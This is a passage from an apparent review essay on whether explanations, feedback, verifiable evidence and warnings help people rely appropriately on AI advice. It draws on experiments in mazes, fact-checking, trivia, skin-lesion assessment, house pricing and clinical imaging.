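Teams that had explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than their better member working alone. For teams that had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but the interval includes zero, so these teams may have had no advantage. The difference between the two estimates was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

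This comparison can't prove that feedback caused the difference, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies that gave feedback may also have used easier tasks, more motivated participants or AI systems closer to human ability. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the pattern held. But the studies with both explanations and feedback come from only five publications, so other differences could easily remain.

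One of the five is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and law-school questions. It counts towards the positive estimate for explanations with feedback because the human-AI teams beat both people and the AI working alone, although the explanations made no detectable difference.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two experiments that varied interpretability and outcome feedback and measured how far people moved their own predictions towards the AI's. Feedback increased this movement in both experiments, while interpretability had a modest effect that depended on how the researchers defined the measure. Feedback evidently changes how people use advice, but movement towards the AI's prediction doesn't show whether they notice when it is wrong.

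There is some evidence that people learn to make that distinction. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. When the two systems disagreed, the teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Learning may not account for all of the rise, because the questions also changed between rounds. Explanations seem to have played a small part. Teams cited them in 4.4% of decisions to revise an answer, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI systems.

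Feedback would be hard to provide in lending. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues accept that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

### The effort of checking

Even someone who knows that a system makes mistakes may not check a particular recommendation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of the idea, a person checks if

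(1 − p) · B > c

where p is the chance that the AI is right, B is the value of catching an error and c is the cost of checking. If the AI is right 80% of the time and catching an error is worth £5, checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than £1 of the person's time. An explanation can change this decision by lowering c. If reading the explanation takes as long as doing the task, it changes nothing.

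Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, the mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). Without explanations, people followed wrong suggestions more often in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Explanations reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, where solving the maze alone takes far more effort than following a line. They made no clear difference in the easy or medium mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted this result for the easy mazes but had expected explanations to help in the medium ones.

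The later experiments varied the other factors in the calculation. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to use. A drawn route, for instance, takes less effort to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up". Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. When people could put a price on the explanations, they valued them more if the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

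These results are good evidence that overreliance depends partly on effort and reward. Explanations probably help less in other settings, because the researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible flaw.

### A maze route and a list of weights

Suppose the AI had explained its choice of exit with a list of weights, such as 0.4 for the exit's distance from the start and 0.3 for the number of nearby dead ends. Even if the list described the AI's calculation perfectly, a person would still have to solve the maze to check the answer.

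*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this difference explains most of the mixed results on explanations. In Fok and Weld's view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare a maze route to the solution of a hard mathematical problem that may take a very long time to solve but whose solution takes little time to check.

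If people can always tell whether the AI is right, they can accept its right answers and solve the remaining problems themselves. The team's accuracy is then

q + (1 − q) · h

where q is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the problems the AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld use the formula to show that even a very poor AI can help: one that is right 10% of the time would raise an 80% accurate person to 82%. In pilot tests of the mazes, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, perfect checking would give 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.835, or about 97%, if the mazes that defeat the AI are no harder than average for people.

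Feature weights rarely allow such checking. At best they reveal an obvious flaw, such as a lung-cancer classifier's reliance on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why looking for such flaws seldom helps. A system can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, so the explanation raises no suspicion. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then a person who rejects the answer makes a mistake. A person who is only suspicious still has to do the whole task.

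Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. They did in the remaining three, but the explanations may have added nothing, since the AI's advice and confidence scores had produced the same result without them.

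This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations enabled verification, and nearly all the successes involved answering questions, where a written source can show whether an answer is correct. A stronger test would classify the explanations before the experiment. The maze experiments come closest to this, because the researchers predicted in advance that easier checking would reduce overreliance.

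The explanation people need to check an answer also depends on the question. If people must find the nearest of three exits, a route to one doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three. This may help explain why ChatGPT-5's explanations, which discussed every possible answer, worked well in the small law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

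An explanation can help a person check an AI's answer even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the AI reached the answer. For example, an AI might find a maze's exit by some obscure calculation and draw the route afterwards. A person could still follow the route to confirm that the exit was right. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets people verify the answer, though faithfulness may help people learn over time what the system can do. However, an auditor who wants to know why a bank refused an applicant needs a faithful explanation.

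Lending decisions are hard to verify because no explanation can prove that an applicant will repay. Fok and Weld imagine two identical applications for which the system gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in the first case and overreliance in the second, although nobody could have told the cases apart at the time. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know when deciding.

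A loan officer can still check some parts of a lending recommendation. If the system has misread the applicant's income, the explanation "income too low" hides the mistake, but "income of £3,000, from the March payslip" lets the officer find it in seconds.

### Evidence and arguments

Fact-checking is a more realistic test of this idea because people can compare a system's argument with its sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. But these participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026).

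Warren and colleagues made checking easier by placing two evidence documents next to each claim. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and was right about half of them. People then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

One group saw only the verdict and the model's certainty. Another also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. Both kinds of explanation quoted the evidence.

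| | Verdict and certainty only | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Appropriate choices overall | 68.7% | 68.3% | 69.6% |

The last row is derived from the first two and counts a choice as appropriate if the person used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one. The three groups were almost equally accurate, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts (p = 0.164). Uncertainty explanations were meant to reduce overreliance but did not reduce it significantly.

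People who trusted the system less more often reported using the evidence (r = −0.29), while those who trusted it more more often reported using the explanations (r = 0.26). Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The cause could also run in either direction, since distrust may lead people to check the evidence, and checking may reveal mistakes that lower their trust.

The evidence about explanations is firmer because people were randomly assigned to groups. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Explanations partly replaced checking, without a measurable loss of accuracy. That may be because they quoted the relevant passages, so people could judge the verdict without reading everything. Less checking would be more worrying if a model quoted selectively from long documents.

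Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the system successfully. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every group had the evidence. People still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

The trivia tournaments suggest that quoted evidence can persuade people as well as inform them. Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But quotation marks were among the best predictors of which explanation a team chose, while coherent reasoning better predicted whether the AI was right. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both. These are correlations, since explanations weren't assigned to teams at random, but they suggest that a quotation helps most when people check whether it supports the answer.

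### Telling people about a system's limits

A developer could also warn people in advance that a system makes mistakes. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 people in the UK and a model that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a serious skin cancer.

Everyone read an introduction to the system. One group saw no examples. Three groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction greatly, even though the lesion was the same. Each person then rated 15 predictions, each with a reliability score and a map of the image regions that had influenced the model.

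The warning didn't make people more sceptical. Those who saw it alongside two examples rated their trust in the predictions at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. They also estimated the model's accuracy to be about six points higher. They did not differ significantly from people who saw the same two examples without the warning, so the examples may have contributed to the increase.

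Ventura and colleagues judged calibration by how close people's ratings were to measures of the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the 15 cases. That comparison can't show whether people noticed errors. If the model was right on 70% of the cases, someone who rated every prediction 70 would be perfectly calibrated on average without noticing any errors.

The researchers divided the cases into five sets. The set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of their case ratings, compared with about 3% for the introduction. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people noticed the quality of the predictions. But part of the effect is automatic, because calibration was measured as the distance between the ratings and the set's accuracy. Each set had its own accuracy, so this distance would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. The sets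 explained only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, and nobody told participants which predictions were correct. Participants made no medical decisions, so the study does not show whether a warning would change what people do.

### Ranges instead of single counterfactuals

An ordinary counterfactual for a house price might be that the model would have predicted €50,000 less for a living area of 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres, so it shows a little more about how the model behaves.

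Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two with SHAP values and with no explanation in an experiment with 236 people. Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses after seeing the AI's prediction and any explanation. For another 20 houses, they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. They received feedback in both stages. For a final 30 houses, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it, and received no feedback.

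Only interval counterfactuals produced significantly better results than no explanation. In the first stage, people who saw them estimated prices more accurately, and in the last they chose the AI more often. However, the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so these results do not establish that intervals are superior. People who saw intervals were also no better at predicting the AI's outputs, so it is doubtful that they understood the model better.

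Their greater reliance was probably appropriate on average, because people tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves than when they used the AI. But participants in the final stage chose whether to use the AI before seeing its prediction, so they couldn't check it for mistakes. The result shows that they were more willing to delegate, which would have been harmful with a worse model. Röber and colleagues never varied the model's accuracy, so they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the additional trust was warranted. When they hid three of the ten facts about a house, people in every group chose the AI most of the time, and the advantage of intervals disappeared.

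### Clinicians and wrong advice

Noticing errors matters greatly in medicine, but many clinical experiments don't test it well. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so greater trust alone could have produced the benefit.

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with an AI's predictions. Adding a map of the regions that had influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. This was one of only eight studies that the review rated as having a low risk of bias. In another, which involved 118 people without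 medical expertise, counterfactual images led to better understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME and a similar method, but these measures don't show whether people would catch a wrong diagnosis.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice by showing clinicians predictions from a biased model. Explaining the predictions with highlighted images did not protect the clinicians from the model's errors, as one would expect from Fok and Weld's argument. A highlighted area of the lung shows where a model found its evidence, but a clinician still has to read the scan to know whether the diagnosis is right.
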